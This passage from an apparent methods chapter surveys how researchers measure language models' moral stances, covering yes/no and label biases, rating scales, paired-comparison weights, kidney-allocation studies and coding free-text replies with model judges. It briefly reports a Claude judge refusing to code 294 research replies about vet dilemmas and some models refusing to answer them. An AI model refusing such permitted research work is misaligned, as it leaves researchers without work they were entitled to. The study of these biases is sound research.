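The two Claude models strongly favoured a particular word and a particular position in the instruction, but showed no detectable tendency to affirm or reject. When the answers were letters, GPT-5.6-Luna affirmed in 71% of them (a verdict attachment of +0.42), although approve and oppose questions were balanced and a consistent model would have affirmed in half. It looks almost unbiased when the questions use "yes" and "no", so a researcher who checked only for yes-no bias would rank it among the best models in the study.

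One possible explanation is that Luna has a pull towards the word "no" that cancels its pull towards affirming. Another is that the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. Huang found the attachment with every set of labels that went through the full design and at all three reasoning settings, with values from +0.16 to +0.42, so it was not specific to the letters A and B.

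Luna's bias depended on how the question was reversed. Huang's main design changes a single word, from "approve" to "oppose". In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had often done, so that "yes" supported a different course of action in each version. Luna's verdict attachment with A and B fell to +0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its yes/no answers showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no". Sonnet 4.5 kept its large bias, which went from −0.91 to −0.96. Luna's +0.42 therefore describes its answers to approve and oppose questions rather than a general tendency to agree.

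The Sonnet 4.5 figures are based on incomplete data. Each comparison needs four readable answers, for two questions in two orders, and Huang's decoding rule produced all four in only 736 of 1,728 planned sets. The result for verdict attachment rests on 11 dilemmas. A bias of this size is unlikely to disappear with complete data, but its exact value is uncertain.

A researcher who switches from "yes" and "no" to letters to avoid one bias may just exchange it for another. Claude Opus 5 without thinking showed a bias of −0.32 towards B, which almost vanished when the labels were 1 and 2.

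### A reference scale

To tell how far a yes/no answer departs from a model's stance, a researcher needs a measure of the stance that does not use yes/no answers. Huang used the difference between two acceptability ratings, as in the rating row of the nurse's table, but asked the rating question in 24 versions for each dilemma. The versions differed in the scale (to 10 or to 100), the wording (what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do), whether the favourable end was at the top or the bottom, and which course was rated. The stance θ is the average over these versions.

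Ratings could have biases of their own, so Huang checked how much θ moved between equivalent versions. The typical spread was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the pulls in yes/no answers reached 0.9. The ratings serve as a reference because they varied less than the yes/no answers.

Repeating the same version would have added little information. When Huang asked an identical rating question several times, the model gave the same answer every time in 40% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats accounted for only about 10% of the variance between versions. A researcher who can ask 24 questions per dilemma therefore learns more from 24 wordings than from one wording repeated 24 times.

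The scale can also show when an unusual answer reflects an unusual stance. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial course far more acceptable than the rule-following one, with a θ of +0.99, while the average for the other models was −0.67. Huang read a sample of the replies to check for a misreading. The model favoured the sacrificial course whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, and it chose the same course in free text. Its score therefore seems to reflect a real difference in stance from the other models.

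Balanced yes/no questions can give results close to the ratings when the biases are moderate. For Luna without reasoning, the stance from flip pairs correlated at 0.92 with θ across the dilemmas. Huang's free-text condition also agreed closely with the ratings.

### Susceptible or undecided

A small measured bias can mean that the wording hardly affects a model, or that the test contained few cases where it could. A model with a strong preference for the nurse reporting the error will give that answer under any wording, but when the preference is weak, a slight effect of wording may decide the answer. In Huang's data, the two answers in a flip pair agreed where the ratings showed a clear stance and diverged where θ was near zero.

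Huang described this pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The parameter m is the model's *susceptibility*. It says how far the question form shifts the model, measured in units of stance. The parameter s describes *decisiveness*. With a small s, the probability jumps from near zero to near one as soon as the stance passes the tipping point, and with a large s it rises gradually.

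In a dilemma where θ = 0, a model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.1 has p₊ = σ(−2) = 0.12 and p₋ = σ(2) = 0.88, so the bias is −0.76. If θ is 0.8, the probabilities are σ(6) and σ(10), both above 0.99, and the bias is practically zero. The model is equally susceptible in both dilemmas, but it would look reliable on a test made up of clear cases and extremely unreliable on one made up of hard cases.

The bias also depends on the model's decisiveness. If s were 0.5 instead, the bias at θ = 0 would be only −0.20, because the model would mix "yes" and "no" answers more evenly under both wordings. The parameter s is separate from the sampling temperature, which was 1 for every request, while s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

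The fit suggests a different explanation for a near-zero bias in each of three models. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, which left plenty of room for a pull to show, but the estimate of m for the answer word was only −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). This is fairly good evidence of robustness, although the interval still allows for a pull of some size. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that its clear stances hid considerable pulls. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly between the two courses of action (s = 0.03) that the data provide little information about its susceptibility.

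Huang tested the fit's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before decoding any yes/no answers. The fit predicted an average word pull of −0.44 (observed: −0.49) and an average position pull of −0.37 (observed: −0.32). But across individual dilemmas, the predictions correlated with the results at only 0.20 for word pull and 0.39 for position pull. Reusing the old average position pull would also have come closer to the observed average than the fit did. The two parameters are useful for interpreting a small bias, but there is little evidence yet that they can predict a model's response to a particular case.

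### What added reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. With a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, the yes-no bias moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 for Haiku 4.5. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, the change was 0.28.

Other pulls remained with reasoning. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, but Huang found no clear change in the pull towards a word. The answers with maximum reasoning date from about two weeks after those without reasoning, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed. GPT-5.4-mini's yes-no bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

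GPT-5.6-Luna's yes-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every reasoning setting, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Someone who looked only at yes/no answers would miss this improvement and conclude that reasoning had no effect on the model.

A reasoning setting is also a poor indicator of how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of requests, and Luna used none in 60.5%. In one configuration, Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven. A study that relies on such settings to compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning" may be comparing nearly identical conditions, so it should report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

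### The limits of Huang's evidence

The study made more than a million requests, but each comparison rests on at most 18 dilemmas. The estimates are therefore precise for these dilemmas but don't show what would happen with others. Huang analysed the other two of the 20 dilemmas, both about a vet, separately because some models refused to answer them. Huang's simulations suggest that the study's 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. Even so, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one detectable pull after a correction for the number of tests within each configuration.

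All the main dilemmas come from published research, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. A model might give a more settled answer to a famous case from its training data than to a new one. This matters less when comparing two wordings of the same dilemma, since the model's earlier exposure to the dilemma is the same for both.

A more basic difficulty is that "approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites. Someone with no firm view about reporting the error could honestly say they neither approve of it nor oppose it. The formula would count their two "no" answers as bias, even though the answers are consistent.

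Huang offers some evidence against this explanation. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, so if indecision produced the double "no", both models should have shown it. But without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's word pull was −0.70 and GPT-5.4-mini's was −0.03. The pull also largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although the questions still asked about approving and opposing. Indecision is therefore unlikely to have caused the largest biases, though it could explain part of the smaller ones.

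### Labels and order in the Moral Machine

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar problems with different dilemmas and older models. They re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave language models the Moral Machine task, which was originally designed for people. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the respondent must choose which of two groups dies. The groups can differ in size, age, gender, fitness and social status, and one may consist of pets. The model answers "Case 1" or "Case 2".

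With Llama 2 7B chat and 50,000 scenarios, Oh and Demberg first obtained practically the same results as Takemoto. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose B in almost every valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

This was odd, because a model that always picks the same label should show no preference for the young or the old. It happened because the program that generated the scenarios had distributed attributes unevenly between the two cases. For example, it had assigned "old" 6,385 times to Case 1 and only 2,071 times to Case 2, so a model that habitually chose one label would seem to have a preference about age. Once Oh and Demberg had balanced the scenarios, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and most of its apparent preferences were close to zero. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still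 showed some clear preferences.

Oh and Demberg then gave four open models the balanced scenarios, each in 16 forms. They made small edits, such as swapping labels or contents, changing the punctuation between sections and turning an instruction into a question, and tried each edit with both sets of labels. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 forms for 12.61% of the scenarios, and the other three models did so for at most 1.28%.

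The largest model was more consistent than its figure suggests. Sixteen coin tosses would all agree only 0.003% of the time, so its answers depended on much more than chance. One form listed option B before option A, which is very unusual, and this alone changed about half of the model's answers. The replies were also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some would have differed even with the same prompt.

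The results for individual attributes are more informative. Oh and Demberg selected about a thousand scenarios for each attribute in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the model's answer to the original prompt with its answers to an edited prompt under both sets of labels, and counted a reversal unless all three matched. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average reversal rate was 16% for choices between humans and pets and 22% for choices between more and fewer lives. It rose to 70% for gender, close to the 75% that random guessing would produce. This fits Huang's data, where the form of the question had the most influence on dilemmas that left the model undecided.

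As a control, Oh and Demberg added scenarios with an obvious answer, in which the car could either kill people or spare them. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Oh and Demberg conclude that large models can follow the instructions but are not capable of complex moral reasoning.

The evidence does not support such a broad conclusion. A model that gives no weight to gender when deciding who should live has no basis for choosing in the gender scenarios, but the instruction to answer with one word forces it to choose. If its answer then changes with the label, this shows that it has no preference, which many people would consider right. The reversals between humans and pets are harder to defend, because the model had a clear preference there and an irrelevant edit sometimes overrode it.

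## What one verdict leaves out and what many verdicts can recover

Suppose a researcher has removed all these biases and can be confident that a model thinks the nurse should report the wrong dose. The model could still have reached that answer in many ways, and the verdict alone leaves several things open:

| What the verdict leaves open | Possibilities behind "report it" |
|---|---|
| Which facts the model noticed | It took the request for silence into account, or it overlooked it |
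| How it weighed them | Loyalty to the colleague counted for nothing, or it almost decided the matter |
| Which principle it applied | Nurses have a duty to report errors, or reporting protects the next patient |
| What would change its answer | It would advise silence if the colleague could lose their job, or it would never advise silence |
| Whether it was undecided or lacked information | It was sure, or it wanted to ask how the hospital treats honest mistakes and had no way to do so |

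Two models can even give the same verdict for opposed reasons. A strict model might answer "report it" because it judges that the hospital should punish the colleague for carelessness. A lenient model might judge punishment wrong but give the same answer because it expects the hospital to offer training. The prospect of punishment thus counts in favour of reporting for the strict model and against it for the lenient one. If the researcher adds that the hospital dismisses anyone who makes a dosing error, the strict model will probably still answer "report it", but the lenient one may switch to staying silent. A second verdict on a slightly different case can therefore distinguish the models without either having to explain its answer.

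### Varying the facts of a case

A *factorial vignette* design makes such changes systematically. The researcher chooses facts that might matter, writes two or more versions of each, and combines the versions in every possible way. For the nurse, the facts could be whether the patient came to harm and whether the hospital retrains or dismisses staff who make errors. That gives four vignettes. The researcher puts each one to the model many times, balancing the form of the question, and records how often the model recommends reporting. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

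| | Hospital retrains staff | Hospital dismisses staff |
|---|---|---|
| Patient unharmed | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Patient harmed | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The average effect of dismissal is the mean of the right column minus the mean of the left, or 0.575 − 0.925 = −0.35. The same calculation on the rows gives an average effect of harm of +0.30. The table also shows an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one fact depends on the other. The threat of dismissal lowers the share by 0.60 if the patient was unharmed but by only 0.10 if the patient was harmed, so the average of −0.35 describes neither situation well.

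Moral Machine studies usually measure preferences by average effects of this kind. MINT cites a study of 52 models by Ahmad and Takemoto in which GPT-4 often leaned the same way as people but much more strongly, with effects above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6.

The design can also include a feature that should make no difference. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, took 17 sentences about good and bad acts and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. The moral ratings given by the open model Qwen2.5 7B were almost unrelated to the grammar, but its grammar ratings were influenced by the morality of the acts. On a scale from −10 to +10, it rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 and that of one about paying for clean water in poor villages 9.29. If the sentences about bad acts had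 also contained more errors, nobody could have separated the effects of morality and grammar.

The number of vignettes grows quickly with the number of facts. Seven facts with two versions each already require 128, which is one reason researchers often use paired comparisons instead.

### Estimating weights from paired comparisons

In a *paired comparison*, the model sees two cases and chooses between them. The researcher describes each case by a list of features and assumes that every feature has a fixed weight. The probability of choosing case A over case B is then

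P(choose A) = σ(Σ wₖ(xₖᴬ − xₖᴮ))

Here xₖᴬ is the value of feature k in case A, wₖ is its weight, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Huang's susceptibility curve. A feature with the same value in both cases drops out of the sum. If a feature's weight is positive, a higher value makes a case more likely to win.

Suppose the model reads about two dosing errors and has to say which is more important to report. The features are harm (1 if the patient came to harm, 0 if not) and repetition (1 if the colleague has made the same error before, 0 if not). These are the invented results, averaged over both orders of presentation:

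| Error A | Error B | Difference in harm | Difference in repetition | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, first time | No harm, first time | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| No harm, repeated | No harm, first time | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Harm, first time | No harm, repeated | 1 | −1 | 0.73 |

When only harm differs, the formula reduces to 0.88 = σ(w_harm). The inverse of σ is the log of the odds, so w_harm = log(0.88 / 0.12) = 2.0. When only repetition differs, w_repetition = log(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.0, so harm counts twice as much as repetition.

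The estimates did not use the comparison between a harmful first error and a harmless repeated one, so it can test them. They predict a share of σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.73, which matches the model's answers. A share of 0.40 would have meant a problem with the weights or the formula.

Real studies have more pairs than weights, and the answers never fit perfectly. Software then searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising

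Σ [nᴬ log p + nᴮ log(1 − p)]

over all pairs, where p is the predicted probability of A, and nᴬ and nᴮ are the numbers of times the model chose each case. Researchers can add a constant inside σ to absorb a pull towards whichever option carries the label A.

Some studies report e^w, the *odds ratio*, instead of the weight. In the example, harm multiplies the odds of choosing an error by e^2.0, or about 7.4. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) uses odds ratios to report how a model's choice between ethical values in medical cases changes when a medical team or an individual decides rather than a committee.

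The method needs some variation in the answers. If a model chooses A every time, the odds are infinite and so is the estimated weight. The researcher learns which case the model prefers but not by how much.

### Who gets the kidney

This problem comes up in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), presented at FAccT in June 2026. The researchers asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier experiments.

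The first set of 14 scenarios described patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependants. The patients differed in one attribute in nine scenarios and in several in the other five. Each model answered the set 60 times at a temperature of 1, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer all 60 times in 13 of the 14 scenarios.

Models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but diverged over dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependants when nothing else differed, while most people chose the one with more.

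That result may be partly a position effect. In all three scenarios where the patients differed only in their number of dependants, Patient A, who was described first, had fewer. When Dickerson and colleagues described Patient B first, Claude's preferred patient changed in 36% of the 14 scenarios, all of which involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

A second experiment tested priorities. It combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission) into eight patients, which makes 28 pairs. The 289 human participants judged all of them, and each model did so 30 times. The researchers then calculated how often each patient won. Three of the models show how much priorities can differ:

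| Patient | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, light drinker, healthy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Young, light drinker, cancer | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Young, heavy drinker, healthy | 72% | 43% | 60% |
| Young, heavy drinker, cancer | 53% | 34% | 42% |
| Old, light drinker, healthy | 47% | 68% | 58% |
| Old, light drinker, cancer | 31% | 51% | 41% |
| Old, heavy drinker, healthy | 16% | 11% | 16% |
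| Old, heavy drinker, cancer | 0% | 7% | 1% |

DeepSeek-R1 ranked every young patient above every old one, and Llama 3.3 ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker. In the choice model, each had one weight larger than the other two combined, so no advantage in the other two attributes could outweigh it. People generally put age before drinking, but if a young patient drank heavily and had had cancer, they would still choose an old patient with neither problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the eight patients in the same order as people did, though some neighbouring patients were only one or two points apart.

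A single verdict would not have shown most of this. All the models' answers matched people's on the two best and the two worst candidates, so a researcher who asked only about those four would have found no difference in values.

The priorities in the table changed with how the questions were asked and how the choices were combined. With each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku went from putting drinking first to ranking every young patient above every old one. Ranking by share of wins gave Claude a mixed order, but the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that conflicts least with the individual contests, put all its light drinkers ahead of all its heavy ones. A statement such as "this model puts drinking before age" should therefore include the protocol.

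In a third experiment, the researchers used cases on which people are known to disagree. Models matched people closely when one patient was better in every respect. In several contested cases, however, most models preferred the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and to how many hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list.

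### When the model may decline to choose

Across the 14 scenarios, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for the eight models with reported figures. The human figure measures disagreement between different people, each of whom may have been sure, while a model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly, so the gap doesn't show that models are less torn than people. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a single deployed system may end up advising everyone. That is a good reason to care about the lack of variety in a model's answers, but it doesn't establish how undecided the model is in a given case.

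They tested indecision more directly by adding the option "Flip a coin". People used it across most of the scenarios, but models used it very rarely. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models did, but much less often than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

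This rules out the simplest explanation for the models' decisiveness, that the format gave them no alternative. The human coin flips are harder to interpret. In Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news report, Hosseini suggests that people may be indecisive because they do not want to accept agency. Someone could have a clear preference and still not want to decide who dies. A model that picks a patient may be as torn as a person who flips the coin but more willing to answer, so the coin-flip option cannot separate uncertainty about whom to choose from reluctance to make the choice.

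Training can make models use the option of flipping a coin without teaching them when to use it. The team fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. When a choice was required, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy in predicting new decisions by the same people from 58% to 77%. When a coin flip was also allowed, the models never used it before fine-tuning and often did afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

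### Abstract values and concrete cases

Questionnaires also combine many answers, by grouping questions that are supposed to measure the same value. This can separate principles that a single verdict merges. A model that refuses to sacrifice one person to save five seems to reject utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being. But utilitarianism also implies that people should help strangers as readily as friends, and the model may accept that part.

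*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured the two parts separately in 15 older models, on a scale from 1 to 7. Gemini Pro 1.0 was far more utilitarian than people about impartial help, scoring 5.82 against their average of 3.65, and far less utilitarian about causing harm for a greater good, scoring 1.65 against 3.31.

A value that a model endorses in general may have little influence on how it judges a specific case. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since replaced. One questionnaire asked how relevant considerations such as fairness or loyalty are to right and wrong. The other presented 68 concrete violations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked how wrong each was. Each model answered both questionnaires 200 times, with the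 order reversed in half the runs, and the researchers treated each valid run as one participant.

Nunes and colleagues measured consistency within each questionnaire using Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers about the same value rise and fall together. GPT-4 averaged 0.81 on the abstract questions and 0.72 on the concrete ones, Claude averaged 0.46 and 0.91, and people averaged 0.74 and 0.87. But the models' abstract answers barely predicted their concrete ones, which Nunes and colleagues called hypocrisy. The abstract answers explained less than 8% of the variance in most of the concrete ratings and about 10% at best, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

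The low figures have a less damning explanation. Among people, the link exists because some care more about loyalty than others, and those who care more judge disloyalty more harshly. Repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering repeatedly. If that person's values were perfectly stable, the remaining variation would be noise, and noise in one questionnaire would not predict noise in the other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists limited variance among the known weaknesses of such data.

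The newer *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing values within each respondent. Ten models and 47 people answered a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They then chose between actions in situations taken from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. For each respondent, the researchers correlated the ten questionnaire scores with how often the respondent chose each value. The average correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

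This result confirms that a model's general statements poorly predict its choices, in line with the weak correlations Shen and colleagues found between values and rated actions. It is not an exact replication, because the questionnaires and the theory of values differ. People did only slightly better than models, so this is weak evidence of a defect specific to models.

### What the weights do and do not describe

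Weights summarise choices, and different processes can produce the same choices. DeepSeek-R1 might follow a rule such as "save the younger patient", or it might add up all the attributes with a very large weight on age, and the 28 comparisons would come out the same either way.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted the choice model to decisions by four small language models about drugs, policies and software, each described by four attributes. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute that the language model named as most important matched the one with the largest fitted contribution only 61% of the time. Either the language model's report or the reconstruction could be wrong. These were not moral decisions, but nothing in the method is specific to drugs, policies or software.

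The weights also depend on which features the researcher included. A younger patient will usually live longer with a new kidney, so if the descriptions leave out life expectancy, a model that chooses only by years of life gained will appear to put a large weight on age. More data on age, drinking and dependants cannot correct this. Researchers can ask a model directly which features matter and how much, as *Discerning What Matters* (2025) does, although that relies on the model's own account.

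The formula also assumes that each feature adds the same amount in every case. But the nurse's loyalty to the colleague, for example, might count only when the patient is not in danger. The philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised this assumption about morality in "The additive fallacy" (1988), which *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) cites in its study of how people decide kidney cases. A researcher can add interactions between features to the formula, but only the ones they think of.

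Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested the assumption on ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models first compared people described by a single act, which gave each act a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. They then compared people described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of the pairs.

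An additive formula approximates these judgements well, but it misses a small preference for extreme goodness that appeared in all ten models. A person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong beat a person with two minor virtues by an average of 35 points, even though the sums were nearly equal. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of the time.

Because the formula gives every option a score, it also assumes that the options can be ranked. If a model finds disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than desecration and desecration worse than disloyalty, no set of scores will fit. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles in five models with reasoning switched off. Each model compared violations of seven moral principles in all 21 possible pairs. The five models, six sets of vignettes and two orders of presentation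 gave 60 sets of choices. A set passed if a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer in every pair.

Of the 60 sets, 36 produced a consistent ranking, far more than expected by chance. Deciding the 21 pairs by coin toss would produce one only about once in 400 attempts. But only eight sets still passed when every preference had to reach a probability of 0.9, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Presenting the same pairs in the opposite order also changed the ranking or the set of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

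When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the instability disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The researchers regard the averaged ranking as an artefact of averaging. That judgement is too strict where the sets differ in order of presentation, because averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel a bias towards one position. Averaging over different vignettes is harder to justify, because it can produce a ranking that the model did not follow in any of them.

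## Free-text answers and how they are turned into data

In every method so far, the model picks from options that the researcher wrote. With a *free-text answer*, it replies in its own words. Option labels and positions can't bias the reply, and the model can give a conditional answer. The readout is harder, though, because someone has to decide how to classify each reply before it can be counted.

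### From a reply to a code

The researcher describes a case and asks what the model would do. A coder, either a person or a second language model (a *model judge*), then reads each reply and assigns it to a category. In this step, called *transcription*, the coder should record the decision stated in the reply, even if the coder thinks it is wrong.

For the nurse's case, the categories could be "report", "stay silent" and "no clear commitment". Suppose one reply reads: "I'd speak to my colleague first, but I would report the error today." The coder records "report", because the model would report the error regardless of what the colleague says. Another reply reads: "If the hospital treats honest mistakes fairly, I'd report it. If people lose their jobs over them, I'd keep quiet and watch my colleague closely." The case does not mention how the hospital treats mistakes, so the coder records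 "no clear commitment". Without this third category, the coder would have to guess, which would reintroduce the forced choice at the coding stage.

With the extra category, the average depends on how conditional replies are counted. Suppose that out of ten replies, six commit to reporting, one commits to silence and three are conditional. If reporting counts as +1 and silence as −1, the average over the committed replies is (6 − 1) / 7 = 0.71. If the conditional replies count as zero, it is (6 − 1) / 10 = 0.50. Leaving them out can be badly misleading, because a model that gave nine conditional replies and one for reporting would score 1.0. A study should therefore report the share of uncommitted replies next to the average.

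### Huang's free-text condition

Huang tried this method on the dilemmas from the crossed yes/no study. The model read the story and the two possible courses of action, followed in one of the twelve prompts by "You must decide. What would you do?" Under this prompt, the model had to give a single course of action in its own words and could not answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. The analysis covers 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations, excluding the two for Claude Haiku 4.5.

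Two judges, one from the Claude Opus family and one GPT model, coded the replies separately:

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both judges recorded the same decision | 22,471 |
| Both recorded "no clear commitment" | 111 |
| One recorded a decision and the other did not | 159 |
| The Claude judge refused to code the reply | 294 |

The first row makes up 97.5% of the total. When both judges returned a code, they agreed on 99.3% of replies and never recorded opposite decisions.

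Two coders who guess will also agree sometimes, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Huang's judges, κ was 0.985.

The models hedged even less than the figure of 97.5% suggests, because more than half of the missing 2.5% comes from replies that the Claude judge refused to code. All 294 of these refusals concerned the two dilemmas about a vet, and the GPT judge found a clear decision in 291 of those replies. Both judges classified only 111 replies as uncommitted.

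But the prompt told the models "you must decide", which discouraged answers such as "it depends". Didenko and colleagues mention a spot check from CDEval, an earlier benchmark of cultural values, in which five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favoured neither option. Six answers from an old model are weak evidence, but they show that free-text answers do not always contain a verdict.

Huang then compared the decisions with the acceptability ratings, which were the reference scale. Each committed reply was scored +1 or −1, and the average for a dilemma was its free-text stance. Across dilemmas, this stance correlated with the ratings at a median of 0.87 over the 21 configurations (range 0.77 to 0.94). The median correlation with the balanced yes/no answers was also 0.87.

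Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest yes-no bias of any configuration. Its free-text stance correlated at 0.84 with its ratings but at only 0.70 with its balanced yes/no answers. This is what one would expect if free text avoided the bias, because a strong pull towards "no" means that yes/no answers reveal little of the model's stance, even after averaging.

A correlation of 0.87 means the two methods put the dilemmas in a similar order, but they can still give different estimates of how strongly the model leans toward one answer on a given dilemma.

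### Where coders disagree

All 159 disagreements between Huang's judges were about whether a reply committed to a decision. In 146 of them, the Claude judge labelled the reply a decision and the GPT judge did not, so the two had slightly different thresholds. Nearly half concerned one dilemma about an endowment. Huang also reversed the order of the judges' categories and gave the categories neutral names. Neither change reversed any committed decision.

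Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Huang personally coded 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, such as replies on which the judges had disagreed. Huang agreed with the Claude judge on 87.9% of the replies (κ = 0.80) and with the GPT judge on 78.3% (κ = 0.66). When Huang and a judge both found a decision in a reply, they disagreed about what it was in only one case. Huang also coded 25 of the replies twice, and the two codings matched 88% of the time, about the same as Huang's rate of agreement with the Claude judge. These results are encouraging, but the check would be stronger with coders who had not designed the study.

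The same boundary caused disagreements in the six-language study by Huang and colleagues. Whenever native readers and the judge coded a reply differently, the judge had coded it as taking both sides or setting conditions. Typically the reply took a side and added a reservation, and the readers coded it as taking that side.

In the nurse's case, a model might reply, "I would report it, although I'd feel terrible if my colleague lost their job." A researcher can decide in advance how to code replies like this, for example by counting a reservation as hesitation only if it names a condition under which the model would act differently. Without such a rule, two careful coders can report different rates of hesitation for the same model.

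### Why "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous

The six languages were English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Of the 105 stories, 85 came from a published set with human ratings of wrongness, and the researchers wrote the other 20. The Korean and French versions had only 45 stories.

The fixed rule for the opening word and the judge's reading of the whole sentence often disagreed when the question was negative, but rarely when it was plain. They disagreed because people, and the models trained on their writing, use two different conventions for answering a negative question.

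Suppose the nurse stayed silent and the question is "Do you not agree with what the nurse did?" "Yes" means that the speaker agrees under one convention and does not agree under the other, where it confirms the negative statement.

| The model's view | "Yes" goes with agreeing | "Yes" confirms the negative |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the silence | "Yes, I agree." | "No, I agree." |
| It does not agree | "No, I do not agree." | "Yes, I do not agree." |

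Linguists usually say that English follows the first convention and Japanese the second, while German and French have special words (*doch* and *si*) for rejecting a negative. Speakers don't always follow these conventions, and neither did the models. Their replies to the English question "Do you not agree with what X did?" included all four combinations in the table.

Huang and colleagues measured how often a model's opening word followed the first convention, judging by the rest of its sentence. In English, the average was 99% for questions beginning "Don't you think" but 22% for questions such as "Do you not agree". For questions like "Wasn't that wrong?", the average was 97% in English and 21% in Chinese. Models also differed within the same language. Asked in Japanese "Do you not oppose?", Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly followed the first convention, while Claude Haiku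 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral mostly followed the second.

Reversing the rule for interpreting "yes" and "no" after negative questions doesn't solve the problem, because the right rule varies with the wording, the language and the model. Reading the whole sentence does. When read whole, the sentences that opened with "yes" or "no" after negative questions gave story scores that correlated at 0.94 with scores from unconstrained sentences. The average correlation with human ratings of wrongness was 0.63 for unconstrained sentences after either kind of question, but for the opening word alone it fell from 0.60 after plain questions to 0.25 after negative ones.

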